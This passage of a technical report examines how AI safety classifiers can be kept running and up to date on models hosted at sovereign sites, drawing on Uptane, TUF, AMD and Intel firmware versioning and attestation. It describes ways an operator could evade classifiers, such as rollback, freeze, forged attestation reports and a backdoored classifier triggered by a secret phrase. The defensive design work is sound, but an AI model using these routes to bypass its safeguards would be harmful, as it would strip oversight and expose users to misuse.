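AMD and Intel also use minimum versions for their firmware, where the hardware itself helps prove which version is running.

For a sovereign site, the choice in the third column matters most. If a classifier developer could change a label or a minimum alone, it could retire a weak version everywhere within hours. It could also stop a government's model from restarting, which the Fable 5 recall gave foreign governments reason to fear. If the government controls the minimum, it avoids that risk but can keep an old classifier in service indefinitely.

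### Making sure the classifier runs

An execution policy lists what the host may do but doesn't force the host to do any of it. Under the example rule, an operator could start the model's container without ever starting the classifier's, and every hash and signature would still be valid.

In Johnson and colleagues' system, a policy can keep a record of earlier actions and use it in later decisions, for example to stop the host from mounting two disks in the same place. A classifier policy could use this record to block the model's container from starting until the classifier had started, and to block any request to shut down the classifier before the model's container. The classifier might still crash, so the inference server should also refuse any request that hasn't passed through the classifier.

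Anthropic suggested a similar approach in its 2025 confidential-inference design, in which a small trusted loader runs in an isolated virtual machine. The loader decrypts data, sends it to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without weakening the system's security. The server interacts with the loader as it would with an AI chip, but the loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A separate key server gives the loader its decryption keys after attestation.

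The loader Anthropic describes resembles Azure's arrangement. In both, a stable measured component accepts changing programs from a trusted signer. Anthropic does not describe a minimum version. Without one, somebody could give the loader an old program with a valid signature.

Anthropic wrote that it might later add safeguards to the loader, including "requiring a signature from a safety classifier in order to run inference". It didn't say what the classifier would sign. The classifier might sign each prompt it allows, and the loader would refuse any prompt without a signature. An operator then couldn't get answers from the model without running the classifier.

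The loader would also need a rule for which classifiers' signatures to accept. If versions 42 and 43 used the same signing key, the loader couldn't distinguish them by signature. Giving each version its own key would solve this, but the loader would then need either an updated list of keys or both a certificate stating each classifier's version and a minimum version. A signature on the prompt wouldn't cover the reply. To enforce an output classifier, the loader would have to hold back each part of the reply until the classifier had approved it.

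Anthropic described all this as early research and said it was too soon to predict which features it might offer. It was implementing the loader, but the classifier signature was only a possible addition. The design also relied on Anthropic's computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. That reliance is reasonable when the provider is a trusted cloud company, but less so when the provider is a site operator who might want to bypass the classifier.

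### Trusting releases that don't exist yet

A signer rule lets a customer confirm only that the site runs something the developer has signed, whereas an exact hash lets it have one build audited and confirm that the site runs that build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a customer who can't verify the program independently has to trust the model's owner as well as the service provider. They also cite a RAND report that, for the models most in need of protection, calls for code in the TEE to be "prespecified, audited, and signed". By itself, a rule that admits all future versions ensures only that the code is signed.

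The developer might make a mistake, or its own government might order it to sign a classifier that blocks topics another government wants to discuss. A classifier also reads every prompt, so a malicious one could try to leak them. Johnson and colleagues state that their system can't protect users from a compromised container that the policy allows.

An operator that runs its own site has some protection because the developer can sign version 44 but can't install it. The operator can test version 44 first or decline it, as long as the minimum version stays at 43 or below. Customers of a partner's cloud usually can't do either, so they may prefer to require an exact hash for the parts that handle their data and use a signer rule only for the classifier, with the classifier's container cut off from the network.

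A public log of builds makes a dishonest release easier to discover. Researchers at Microsoft proposed one in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023). Their code transparency service keeps an append-only ledger of the code that confidential services use. Anyone can add records, which can't then be removed unnoticed. Before registering code, the service can run automatic checks, such as whether a program uses approved versions of its libraries. If an auditor later finds a problem, the ledger shows who signed and registered the code.

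Apple uses a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for a user's own device. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements appear in the log can read it. Apple also promises to publish the software images for outside inspection within 90 days of logging them. It can therefore release new software without asking each user to approve a hash, but it can't secretly send one user's requests to a special build. Apple makes both the devices and the servers, so it can build the check into both. On a partner's cloud, the customer would need its own software to check the log before sending a prompt.

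A log of classifier versions would let every site confirm it had received the same version 43 as everyone else. It would also help against a freeze attack, because a connected site could see that version 44 existed. A disconnected site would have to wait for someone to carry in a recent copy of the log.

If a classifier changes every 30 days and outsiders have to wait 90 days to inspect its image, three newer versions may be out before they examine the first. Publishing the weights sooner would help auditors but also attackers, who could test jailbreaks against their own copy as often as they liked. The developer could instead log only the hash and let a few chosen auditors inspect the weights in private, but everyone else would have to trust those auditors.

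An append-only log also keeps old builds forever, so a site that accepted every logged build would still accept version 42. The log must be paired with a minimum version or an expiry date.

A log entry also doesn't show the customer how well the classifier works. A build that blocks nothing can still be validly signed and logged. The developer could attach signed test results, such as the attack success rate and the share of harmless questions refused, and the log could be set to reject builds without them. After Anthropic's 2025 repair, for example, an entry could have included how many more graduate-level biology questions the classifier refused. A vaccine laboratory would learn much more from that figure than from a hash, though it would still want to test the classifier on its own questions.

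## Uptane: dividing the power to sign between maker and operator

A minimum-version rule lets a developer release a new classifier without asking anyone to approve its hash, but it gives great power to whoever holds the signing key. Carmakers face the same risk with over-the-air updates, because a thief with a manufacturer's only signing key could install malicious code in every car the manufacturer had sold. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, therefore uses two sets of keys, one to sign the software and the other to sign instructions for which vehicle installs it. With classifiers, the developer could sign each build and the site's operator could sign the order to install it.

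Uptane builds on The Update Framework (TUF), a general design for secure software updates. Uptane's standard suggests medical devices and autonomous aircraft as other possible uses, but not AI classifiers, so the classifier examples here are analogies.

### Four signing roles

The Update Framework (TUF) divides signing into roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own metadata, a small file that describes the software or the other metadata files. TUF's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles and says every signed file must have an expiry date. Uptane's deployment guide suggests how many keyholders should sign for each role.

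| Role | What its file contains | Suggested signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles and the number of signatures each needs | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each piece of software | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot file | 1 of 2 |

A device first checks whether the root file has changed, then downloads the timestamp file to see if anything is new. If so, it downloads the snapshot file, the targets file and finally the software, checking each against the file before it.

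The last column gives signature thresholds, which are unrelated to a classifier's risk threshold. When a targets file needs signatures from three of four keys, a thief with two keys can't validly sign one, and the publisher can lose one key and keep working. The root role needs five of eight, so it stays secure if four keys are stolen and usable if three are lost.

Uptane also recommends keeping the root and targets keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box, so that an attacker who breaks into the update server can't reach them. The timestamp key is harder to place because the file it signs needs frequent renewal. Keeping the key online allows automatic renewal but makes the key easier to abuse, while keeping it offline encourages longer expiry dates, which give an attacker more time to hide an update.

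The root role can replace any key. A new root file needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones, so a device can verify each new root file in turn, starting from the one it began with. This would help with attestation because the hardware could measure a small updater program and its first root file, and later changes to the keys or the classifier would not affect that measurement. An operator that substituted its own root file would change the measurement and would not receive the key for the model.

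### An image repository and a director

Uptane uses two separate repositories, each with all four roles. The image repository holds the software from the manufacturer and its suppliers. People manage it, sign its targets files with offline keys, and update it perhaps every two weeks or every month. It offers the same files to all vehicles.

The director is an automated service that decides what each vehicle should install. It keeps an inventory of each vehicle's small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs). It signs instructions on demand, so its targets key has to be online. Requiring several online keys wouldn't help, because an attacker who took over the server could use them all.

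To get an update, the vehicle's main computer sends the director a signed list of its installed software. The director replies with a list of what to install. The vehicle then looks up the same software in the image repository and checks that the size and hash match those from the director. The compatible hardware and the release counter, Uptane's equivalent of a security version number, should also match. The vehicle rejects the update if anything differs.

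Normally the manufacturer runs both repositories, but Uptane also allows for fleet owners, such as rental companies and armed forces, that want control over their own vehicles. In one arrangement, the fleet owner runs the only director and alone decides which of the manufacturer's updates its vehicles install. In the other, the manufacturer and the fleet owner each run a director, and a vehicle installs only what both have ordered.

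A government hosting a foreign company's model would probably prefer the first arrangement. The second would let the developer block an unsuitable choice, but would delay an urgent classifier fix until both directors agreed.

### Old, hidden and mismatched files

Uptane's standard names the attacks it is meant to withstand, and most have an obvious classifier version.

| Attack | Classifier version | What Uptane does |
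|---|---|---|
| Rollback (a downgrade attack) | The host offers build 42 to a server that already has build 43 | Rejects metadata with a lower version number and software with a lower release counter |
| Freeze | The host keeps presenting last month's signed files | Compares each file's expiry date with a trusted clock |
| Mix-and-match | The host pairs a new filter with an old threshold file | Checks targets files against the snapshot file, and the director checks that the pieces work together |
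| Partial bundle installation | The host delivers the new filter but blocks its threshold file | Reports what each device installed, but doesn't guarantee that all the pieces arrive |
| Arbitrary software | The host supplies a filter that blocks nothing | Requires valid signatures and matching entries in both repositories |

A filter paired with the wrong threshold file could be as bad as no filter at all. Suppose build 42 blocks any reply with a risk score above 0.8. Build 43 uses a different scale, on which dangerous replies typically score about 0.6, so its threshold file sets the limit at 0.5. A server running build 43's filter with build 42's limit would let most dangerous replies through, even though both files are genuine.

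If separate teams sign the filter and the thresholds, the snapshot file lists the current version of each team's targets file. The updater would then reject an old threshold list offered alongside the new filter. But the host could pass on all the correct metadata and still block the threshold file itself. Uptane leaves all-or-nothing installation to the manufacturer and suggests retrying or having a central computer coordinate the switch.

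This is easier to solve for a classifier than for a car with dozens of ECUs. The developer can put the weights, threshold and policy text in one file with one hash. If the files have to stay separate, the updater can keep running the old set until every new file has arrived and passed its checks. A probe and its main model also need to be updated together in one of these ways.

### The developer signs and the operator orders

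Suppose a government runs a model on 100 servers in its own data centre, each with a measured updater inside its TEE. The servers are running build 42 of the classifier when the developer learns of a jailbreak that this build misses.

1. The developer trains build 43. Three of its four release managers sign a targets file with the build's hash, size and release counter, and the developer signs new snapshot and timestamp files.
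2. The operator tests build 43 on its own questions. Its director then signs an order for ten servers to install it.
3. The updater on each server checks both sets of signatures and expiry dates. It confirms that the two sources describe the same build and that the release counter hasn't gone down.
4. The updater installs the build and sends the operator a signed report. If all goes well, the director orders the other 90 servers to follow.

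None of these steps changes the updater's measurement, so nobody has to approve a new one.

As with Azure's signed components, the developer can publish a build but can't install it, and the operator can delay or refuse it. But here the operator also can't roll a server back from build 43 to build 42, as long as the updater retains the highest counter it has received. Ensuring that it does takes some care when the host controls the disk.

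If build 43 refuses too many harmless questions, the operator can ask the developer to sign the old classifier again with a higher release counter. Uptane handles deliberate rollbacks this way. Re-signing is slower because it needs the offline keys, but it prevents anyone from bringing back a weak filter without the developer's agreement.

The operator's approval can be quick because the director is automated. The operator could program it to tell the servers to install any new build that refuses no more than 2 percent of a fixed set of harmless questions. An urgent fix could then reach the servers the same day, and the operator could change the rule at any time.

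Stealing one party's keys would give an attacker only some of these powers.

| What the thief has | What the thief can do | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's online director keys | Order any build on the developer's list with a high enough counter, or keep ordering nothing new | The developer's signatures, to introduce a fake classifier |
| Two of the developer's four targets keys | Nothing | A third targets key |
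| Three targets keys, plus the snapshot and timestamp keys | Put a fake classifier on the developer's list | An installation order from the operator |
| Five of the developer's eight root keys | Replace all the developer's other keys, then list a fake classifier | An installation order from the operator |
| Enough keys from both parties | Install a fake classifier | Nothing |

The operator's order gives limited protection in the third and fourth rows. A fake classifier with valid signatures looks like any other release, and an automated director would order it if it passed the tests. A thief could design one that behaves normally except when its input contains a secret phrase. Uptane lets a publisher require several roles to sign the same software, so the developer could add an independent auditor whose signature every build needs. The auditor's review would lengthen the delay before each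 fix.

If keys are stolen, the root keyholders sign a new file that replaces them. After a break-in at the director, Uptane recommends considering a dealer visit, partly so that a mechanic can inspect the car. The equivalent for an AI site would be to restart every server from a known image and attest each one again.

### A site that blocks updates for a week

Uptane uses expiry dates to defend against freeze attacks. Suppose the developer signs a new timestamp file every day, and each one lasts seven days. The operator lets in the file from 1 June and blocks everything after it. On 3 June a jailbreak becomes public, and the developer releases build 43 to stop it. The site's servers have no sign that anything is wrong until 8 June, when their last timestamp file expires.

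Uptane recommends that a car's ECU still start with a valid image after its metadata expires, so that a missed update doesn't leave the driver stranded. An AI site that followed this advice could keep running build 42 indefinitely. The expired metadata would block further installations and produce an error report, but the jailbreak would still work.

If the updater shuts the model down at expiry instead, much as a lease on the model's key would, the jailbreak works at that site for five days. An operator could hide a fix this way for at most seven days.

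A dispute, a broken network link or a mistake by the developer would then stop the service. On 13 June 2026, a user of Joomla, open-source website-building software that uses TUF, couldn't install an update because the project's timestamp file had expired early that morning. The user reported three days later that the problem had gone. The lapse blocked only the update, but under a rule that stops service at expiry, it would have shut down every site at once.

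Renewing a seven-day file every day gives staff up to a week to notice a failure. A disconnected site has less room for error, because somebody has to carry in a new file at least once a week. A 30-day file would need fewer visits, but would also let the site run an outdated filter for up to 30 days.

As a compromise, the model could keep running after expiry with a stricter classifier setting, which the developer would have to test and include in every build. The updater could lower the risk threshold or refuse all questions about, say, dangerous pathogens. Most of the service would stay available, though a jailbreak that gets very low risk scores might still get through.

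The developer and operator have to choose between these options in advance, because once a site stops receiving files, the developer can't tell the site's software whether the missing fix is for a trivial jailbreak or a universal one.

Expiry also can't make an operator install anything, since the operator could let in every new file and never order build 43. Under Uptane's standard, if the director lists nothing new, the vehicle should normally end its check without opening the image repository's files. This saves time when the manufacturer runs both the director and the image repository, but where the operator runs the director, the updater might never open the developer's files.

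A classifier updater would therefore need two more rules. It would have to check the developer's files on a fixed schedule, whatever the director ordered, and stop running any build the developer had removed from its list. Uptane recommends removing obsolete software from the list, but only to prevent new installations. The second rule would also let the developer shut down a government's model by removing every build. The two sides could limit this power by requiring, for example, 30 days' notice or a second signature for a removal.

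### A clock the host can't set

None of these expiry dates work if the operator controls the clock. Software inside a virtual machine often gets the time from the host. An operator that kept the clock at 5 June could use the 1 June timestamp file indefinitely. Uptane describes this problem and the opposite one, in which a clock set too far ahead makes valid files look expired and prevents updates. It recommends authenticated network time and advises against GPS, because attackers can fake civilian GPS signals.

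An updater in a TEE could send a nonce to a time server that the operator doesn't control. The server would sign the nonce together with the current time. Since the server can't sign the nonce before receiving it, the reply must have been signed after the request, and the current time must be no earlier than the time in the reply. The host can delay or discard the reply, but it can't substitute an older one.

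If no reply comes, the updater could fall back on the limit suggested earlier for leases, which is a fixed number of answers, perhaps 10,000, between time checks. A disconnected site would need its own time server, in hardware that both parties trusted.

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, found that Uptane was unclear about what a vehicle should do when it doesn't receive the current time. The standard didn't tell the vehicle to abandon the update. One passage in the deployment guide advised continuing with the old time, while another advised stopping. An attacker with no stolen keys could block the messages that carry the time and replay old metadata, and a vehicle that continued would accept the old files as current.

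### Adoption and known weaknesses

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) reports that many in the car industry consider Uptane a de facto standard. It has no official implementation, but several open-source projects implement all or part of it, and HERE Technologies and Airbiquity have sold commercial versions. Lorch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers were adding Uptane to Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system used by Toyota, Ford, Mercedes and others. That implementation left out core parts of the standard, including some of the metadata checks. Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation, so they analysed the written design rather than attacking a working system.

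Researchers used software to search a mathematical model of Uptane 2.1 for sequences of messages that broke any of eight security properties. They repeated this analysis for different attackers, from one who could block messages outside the car to one who held stolen root keys. The search found all five previously known vulnerabilities and six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. It also proved that no attack existed in the model for 14 combinations of property and attacker.

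Lorch and colleagues focused on the weakest devices Uptane permits. Some ECUs are too slow to check every signature, so the standard lets them perform partial verification, which can mean checking only the director's targets file. A device that checks only this file never checks the image repository's signatures, so an attacker inside the car's network can install any software on it using only the director's stolen key.

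AI servers have enough computing power to check every signature, but a badly planned site could have the same weakness. If one gateway checked both parties' signatures and then passed builds to 100 servers that checked only the operator's, a thief on the internal network would need only the operator's key to get a build installed, so each server's updater should check both signatures.

An attacker inside the car can create a mixed bundle without stealing any keys, by blocking some pieces of an update and letting others through. In another attack, the attacker intercepts a vehicle's report of its installed software and delivers it later, so the director chooses updates for a configuration the vehicle no longer has. The director rejected any report whose nonce it had already received, but this check didn't catch an intercepted report because its nonce had never reached the director. If the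 director chose the nonce, as the verifier does in attestation, it would prevent this attack.

According to Lorch and colleagues, Uptane 2.1 fixed the replayed reports, while the freeze attack was still an open issue when they published.

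## AMD and Intel firmware: proving a version and resisting downgrades

An updater that refuses old classifiers must record the newest version it has accepted, but an operator that controls the disk may be able to replace that record with an older one. AMD and Intel face the same problem with firmware, the low-level software that runs a processor's security features. If a machine runs firmware with a known flaw, an attacker may be able to read the TEE's memory or forge its evidence, so a verifier needs proof that the machine has the fix. Both companies designed their methods for firmware, so the classifier examples here are extrapolations.

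### AMD's current, committed and reported versions

AMD's SEV-SNP turns a virtual machine into a TEE. A separate security processor on the chip measures the virtual machine and signs the attestation report. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) explains that the report covers the versions of four parts: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode, which controls how the main processor cores carry out instructions. Each part has its own security version number.

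A host can install new SEV-SNP firmware provisionally, then commit to it or roll back. In an example from AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), a host running version 1.51.1 installs 1.51.21. Until the host commits, the only other version the firmware will accept is 1.51.1. The attestation report lists several versions separately, shown here as release numbers for simplicity.

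| Version in the report | What it means | During the trial | After the host commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | The firmware now running | 1.51.21 | 1.51.21 |
| Committed | The limit for rolling back | 1.51.1 | 1.51.21 |
| Reported | The version whose key signs the report | 1.51.1 | 1.51.21, unless the host chooses a lower one |
| Launch | The firmware running when the virtual machine started | 1.51.1 | 1.51.1, until the virtual machine restarts |

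Powell tells verifiers to use the committed version to decide whether a machine has the fixes they care about, and treats the current version as information only, because a host that is trying out a fix can still remove it. By the same reasoning, a site that has installed build 43 of a classifier but can still return to build 42 should count as a build 42 site.

Each firmware version signs with a different key, and customers need time to fetch the new key's certificate from AMD after an update. The reported version lets the host keep signing with the old key in the meantime. The host can therefore report an older version than the one it is running, but it can't report a newer one.

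Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes the launch version as the lowest version the virtual machine ever ran with. The launch version matters because a flaw in the old firmware might have exposed secrets before the host installed the fix. For classifiers, the key-release logs in NVIDIA's design could similarly show which servers' conversations to search for misuse.

### A different signing key for each version

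AMD's earlier chips had one attestation key that never changed, and the firmware version was just a field in the report. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) analysed that design in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*. Shen and Qin (2026) summarise the weakness in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*: an attacker could put old, flawed firmware on a chip, steal the key and then forge reports claiming any version. Updating the firmware afterwards didn't help, because the stolen key was still valid.

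With SEV-SNP, AMD began deriving the key from both a secret in the chip and the firmware's version number. Shen and Qin describe the method, which starts from the highest possible version, 255, and hashes its way down:

`s(255) = the chip's root secret`

`s(v − 1) = hash(s(v))`

Firmware with version number 43 gets s(43), the result of 212 hashes, and firmware with number 42 gets s(42), the result of 213. Anyone who has s(43) can hash it once to get s(42), but nobody can reverse the hash to get s(43) from s(42). Code built permanently into the chip does the hashing, then locks the root secret and erases the values for newer versions before it starts the firmware. The real design repeats this for each layer of software, with an extra step between layers.

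AMD lets new firmware derive old keys on purpose, so that a machine can still open data it saved before an update.

The design does not stop every downgrade. Shen and Qin make the usual confidential-computing assumption that the operator can write an old firmware image to the motherboard's flash memory and restart the machine. The old firmware runs, but it can sign reports only as its own version, and a verifier that requires a newer minimum version will reject them.

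### Locking a model's weights to a classifier version

A developer could build a similar chain for classifiers. A small measured loader in the TEE would hold the developer's secret and give each safeguard build only the value for its own build number. If the developer encrypts a new model's weights with a key derived from s(43), the value for build 43, then build 43 and any later build can open the model, but build 42 can't. The developer doesn't have to re-encrypt the weights for each new classifier.

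At a connected site, the key service can check the build number before releasing the key. The chain is more useful at a disconnected site, where the loader can enforce the minimum without contacting anyone. The chain depends on the loader keeping the secret and measuring each build correctly, because an operator that could pass off build 42 as build 43 would get the newer key.

AMD's chips have some of the necessary parts. A virtual machine can get a derived key from the firmware through a request listed in the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The virtual machine's owner can also sign a block of data that identifies the image and its version. But each chip has different keys, so the developer couldn't use them to encrypt the weights in advance. The developer would have to deliver the weights' key some other way the first time, and the virtual machine could then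 lock its saved copy to the chip and version.

Under either arrangement, an operator keeps what it already has. Suppose the developer delivers a model locked to build 42 in May, then sends another copy of the same model locked to build 43 in June. The operator can keep the May copy and open it with build 42. Servers already running also have the decrypted weights in memory. Version-bound keys therefore do little to retire an old classifier on an existing model. They work better when the developer has a new model to offer, because an operator that wants it has to install the new classifier too.

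The chain also has a fixed length. AMD's has 255 steps, which would last about 21 years if a developer raised the version number every 30 days, but a developer that raised it daily would need a new root secret in less than nine months. A longer chain would fix this with little extra computation.

Shen and Qin discuss mixing a hash of the firmware into the key along with its version number. Altered firmware would then get the wrong key even if it claimed a high version. But new firmware could no longer derive the keys of earlier versions, and AMD couldn't issue two releases under one version number. A classifier locked this way would have the same exact-match problem and couldn't open anything the previous build had saved.

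### When a higher number hides an older part

An AMD report packs the version numbers of all its parts into one 64-bit number, with one byte for each part. On the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, known as Milan, the layout is:

`packed = microcode × 2^56 + SNP firmware × 2^48 + operating system × 2^8 + bootloader`

Glaze (2024), in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report*, warns that a verifier is open to downgrade attacks if it compares this number with a minimum byte by byte from the left.

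Comparing AMD's packed version numbers as single integers can let outdated firmware pass. For example, suppose each version is one digit and the minimum is microcode 5, firmware 4 and bootloader 3, which packs into 543. A machine with microcode 6, firmware 1 and bootloader 3 has the number 613, which is greater than 543, so it passes even though its firmware is three versions too old. In AMD's layout, raising the microcode version by one outweighs any decrease in the other components combined. Operators can update microcode separately, so such a mixture could easily occur.

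The remedy is to give each part its own minimum m and accept a machine only if every part reaches it:

`v_i ≥ m_i for every part i`

*CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), a working copy, gives each byte its own entry. Security notices also list minimum versions for individual components. For one flaw on Milan, Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a minimum SNP firmware version of 0x1D (29 in decimal). The verifier must identify the chip generation, though, because AMD changed the layout for Turin, a later generation. The last byte holds the bootloader's version on Milan but a different component's version on Turin.

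A package of safety filters can have the same problem. Suppose a developer combines the versions of an input filter, an output filter and a threshold file into one number, with two digits for each.

| Package | Input filter | Output filter | Thresholds | Packed number | Comparing packed numbers | Comparing each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12 | 30 | 7 | 123007 | | |
| Site A | 12 | 31 | 7 | 123107 | Accept | Accept |
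| Site B | 13 | 22 | 7 | 132207 | Accept | Reject |
| Site C | 12 | 30 | 6 | 123006 | Reject | Reject |

Site B's input filter is newer than required, which hides the fact that its output filter is eight versions out of date. If the developer made those eight updates to catch disguised replies, all of those disguises still work at site B.

Every part at site A meets its minimum, but even that site could have a new filter with an old threshold file, the mismatch that Uptane guards against. The developer should therefore give each tested combination its own release number and set the minimum for that number. Separate minimums are still useful where a partner supplies one of the filters.

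A version check also depends on the publisher raising the version number with each fix. In December 2025, AMD released a fix for Milan without changing the bootloader's version number. AMD's bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), gives a separate flag for the fix in the attestation report's platform information. A verifier that compares only version numbers might treat fixed and unfixed machines alike.

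Publishers also have to tell verifiers which version numbers to require. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026) first appeared on 15 January, and AMD added the version values for its EPYC chips 43 days later. If a classifier developer announced a fix without the new minimum version, verifiers wouldn't know which versions to reject.

### Intel's recovery process and its year of grace

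Intel does more of the comparison for the verifier. When it fixes a flaw in SGX or TDX, its two kinds of TEE, it starts a process it calls trusted computing base recovery and publishes new data that verifiers use to judge each machine's set of component versions. Intel describes three broad results: the machine has the latest patches as of a certain date, it is out of date, or it has the patches but isn't configured as securely as it should be.

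The party relying on the result then decides what to accept. Intel recommends checking the status, whether its date is within an acceptable grace period, and which security advisories apply. A bank might reject every out-of-date machine, while a research group might allow another 30 days.

Grace periods prevent sudden outages. Intel says that marking machines out of date as soon as it published a fix could deny service to a large share of a company's users. Operators need time because an update to a server's start-up firmware usually has to come through the server's manufacturer, and they have to test it and restart the machine.

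A verifier left on the default setting can go on rating a machine as up to date for a year after Intel publishes a fix. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* explains that verifiers can request "early" or "standard" data, and that the standard data, which is the default, arrives 12 months later. According to Intel, its twentieth recovery began on the early track on 12 August 2025, so the standard track would catch up around August 2026. Verifiers can also request the data for a particular recovery between the two.

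A year's grace is far too long for a classifier. If the developer fixed a jailbreak every 30 days, a site could lack a dozen fixes and still count as current. Separate tracks might still work if each track's grace period depended on the jailbreak's severity, as with the contract deadlines suggested for the CJS scale. The strict track should be the default, so that forgetting to choose a track doesn't give a site extra time.

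Central judgement also carries risks, because one mistake affects every verifier that uses the data. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* says that Intel's early data for its nineteenth recovery required some machines to have a more extensive update than they should have needed to get the best result. During the twentieth recovery, software for checking evidence could omit advisories from its list, though it still gave the correct status. A policy that looked only for a particular advisory might have missed it.

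Firmware rules can also block a classifier update. Suppose a government's server has been running build 42 for months and has to restart to install build 43. If its firmware has gone out of date, the verifier may refuse it a key even though build 43 is approved. The operator could avoid this by leaving build 42 running, and so has a reason to postpone the update. The problem is harder to fix on old hardware. Intel says that once it stops servicing a processor, the machine will no longer get a positive attestation result after the next recovery. A sovereign site that expects to keep its servers for ten years would need to plan for this.

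### Where to keep the highest accepted version

A minimum-version rule works only if nobody can lower the minimum. Suppose an updater in a TEE writes "highest build: 43" to an encrypted and signed file on the server's disk. The operator can't read or edit the file, but if the operator copied the disk last month, when the file contained 42, they can restore that copy. The old file is still validly signed and decrypts, so the updater accepts it and lets build 42 run again.

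Encryption and signatures protect the file's contents but don't show whether the file is the latest one. The updater needs to keep the number, or something it can check the file against, somewhere the operator can't restore to an earlier state.

| Where the number is kept | Why the operator can't easily lower it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses in the processor | Each change to a fuse is physically permanent | The chip has a limited supply, and a mistake can't be undone |
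| A monotonic counter in a security chip | The counter only goes up | A replacement machine starts with a low count |
| A remote verifier | The number is outside the site | The site needs a connection or a recent signed copy |

Fuses suit changes that are rare and final. Using one for each monthly classifier release would waste them, and mistakenly setting the minimum version to 430 instead of 43 could make a server useless. A developer might reserve fuses for releases that fix the most serious jailbreaks.

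Counters are more flexible, but each one covers only its own machine. If a server has been in storage since build 41, its counter still permits build 41, and so does the counter on a new server that has never run a classifier. The updater could get the current minimum from the key service the first time it starts, then use its own counter.

Intel keeps a number on its servers that it raises with each recovery. To detect stale data, a verifier's owner has to ask Intel for the latest number and compare it with the one in the data the verifier is using. A disconnected site has to run its own verifier, and if that verifier stores the minimum on an ordinary disk, the operator can roll back the verifier's disk instead of the server's. The local verifier therefore needs a hardware counter too.

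### Attacks that break the proof

These methods depend on the processor's secrets staying inside it. In May 2026 Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root secret from which a Milan chip derives all its version keys. Anyone with that secret can sign a valid report claiming any firmware version on that chip, including one it has never run. Computing s(43) from s(42) is still impossible, but an attacker who has s(255) can derive s(43) from that instead.

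In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD says that it dealt with the first stage of the attack in 2021 and that this stage doesn't work on modern firmware. AMD told the researchers that extracting the secret depended on that first stage and so needed no further action.

This should satisfy a company that controls its own servers and keeps their firmware up to date, but it is much less reassuring to a developer whose model runs on somebody else's server. The operator can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret and then claim to be running the new version, and the developer can't tell from the attestation report whether this has happened. AMD introduced version-bound keys to make this kind of downgrade harmless, but they no longer do so on Milan.

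In February 2025 AMD disclosed another way to undermine the evidence, a flaw reported by Google researchers that let attackers load their own microcode. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* lists four EPYC series as affected, from the first generation to the 9004, and in April AMD (2025) added chips based on its newer Zen 5 design. AMD released updates, and Shen and Qin note that AMD raised the security version numbers for flaws of this kind, so verifiers could require the fixes.

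In April 2026 a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software-only attack on AMD's chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it lets a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* says the flaw affects some Zen 5 products and that AMD has released or planned fixes.

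Intel's chips have had a similar problem. TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the machine, extracted a key that Intel's TEEs use to prove they are genuine. The researchers built a bot that used the key to produce fake evidence. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists, which name certificates that verifiers should no longer trust, so that verifiers would reject the bot's evidence. But a verifier using a stored copy of the old list would still accept it, as the sample checking tool supplied with the bot did. A disconnected site that rarely refreshes its lists would have the same weakness.

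Chipmakers generally don't promise that their TEEs will resist physical attacks, and AMD repeated this position in its August 2026 bulletin. That is reasonable in a large commercial cloud, where guards and cameras keep most people away from the servers. But at a sovereign site, the government that might want to avoid a classifier update also owns the building and can work on a server for months.

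Forged evidence is more dangerous to a developer than a downgrade. An operator that can forge a report can claim to be running an approved classifier, obtain the key to the weights and run the model with no classifier. Few operators would forge a report just to avoid a classifier that refuses too many biology questions, but an intelligence service that wanted the weights might.

One compromised machine is enough for an attack. A Google engineer writing as deeglaze points out in *Move fast, make shit* that a cloud provider chooses where each job runs, so it can send a target's work to a machine whose secrets it has already extracted. An operator could buy a single old Milan server for this purpose. A developer can make this harder by refusing keys to Milan chips and releasing them only to chips it has registered in advance, since AMD's attestation reports normally identify the chip. The developer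 would have to register each replacement server before the site could use it.

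## Secure Boot: revoking old software that is still validly signed

An ordinary PC starts without approval from a remote verifier, so it has to store its own rules about which software to trust. Secure Boot applies those rules, and it provides the best-documented case of a company trying to withdraw trust from old software on a very large number of machines. Microsoft fixed a flaw in its startup software in January 2022, and almost five years later it still hasn't made every PC reject the vulnerable versions. None of this involved AI, so the comparisons with classifiers are analogies.

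### Why a patch leaves the old version usable

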